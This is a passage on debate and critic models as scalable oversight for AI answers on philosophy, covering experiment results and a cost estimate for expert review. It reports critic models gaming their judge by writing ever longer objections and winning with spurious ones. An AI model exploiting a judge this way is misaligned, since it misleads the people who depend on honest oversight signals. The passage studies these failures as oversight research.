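Critics can also learn rhetoric. Without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room for careful objections. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

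In the first debate experiments, which used human debaters and judges, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Later work found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got good results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results without that advantage were more mixed. In the kidney debate, the debaters and the judge all know the same facts about the pond and the violinist, so philosophy is closer to the condition where results were more mixed.

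A developer could run the same critic on a philosophical system's answers from before and after training, and reward the critic for each flaw that human experts confirm. If the critic's reward is lower after training, the answers have fewer flaws that it can find. Experts with unlimited time should also search a sample themselves, to see whether the others are just better hidden. For now, people have to confirm the flaws, because the language-model judge in the counterexample game accepted about twice as many objections as human raters did. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short objection. At ten minutes each, a thousand objections would take a philosopher about 170 hours, which is feasible for an occasional test but not for every answer a system gives.
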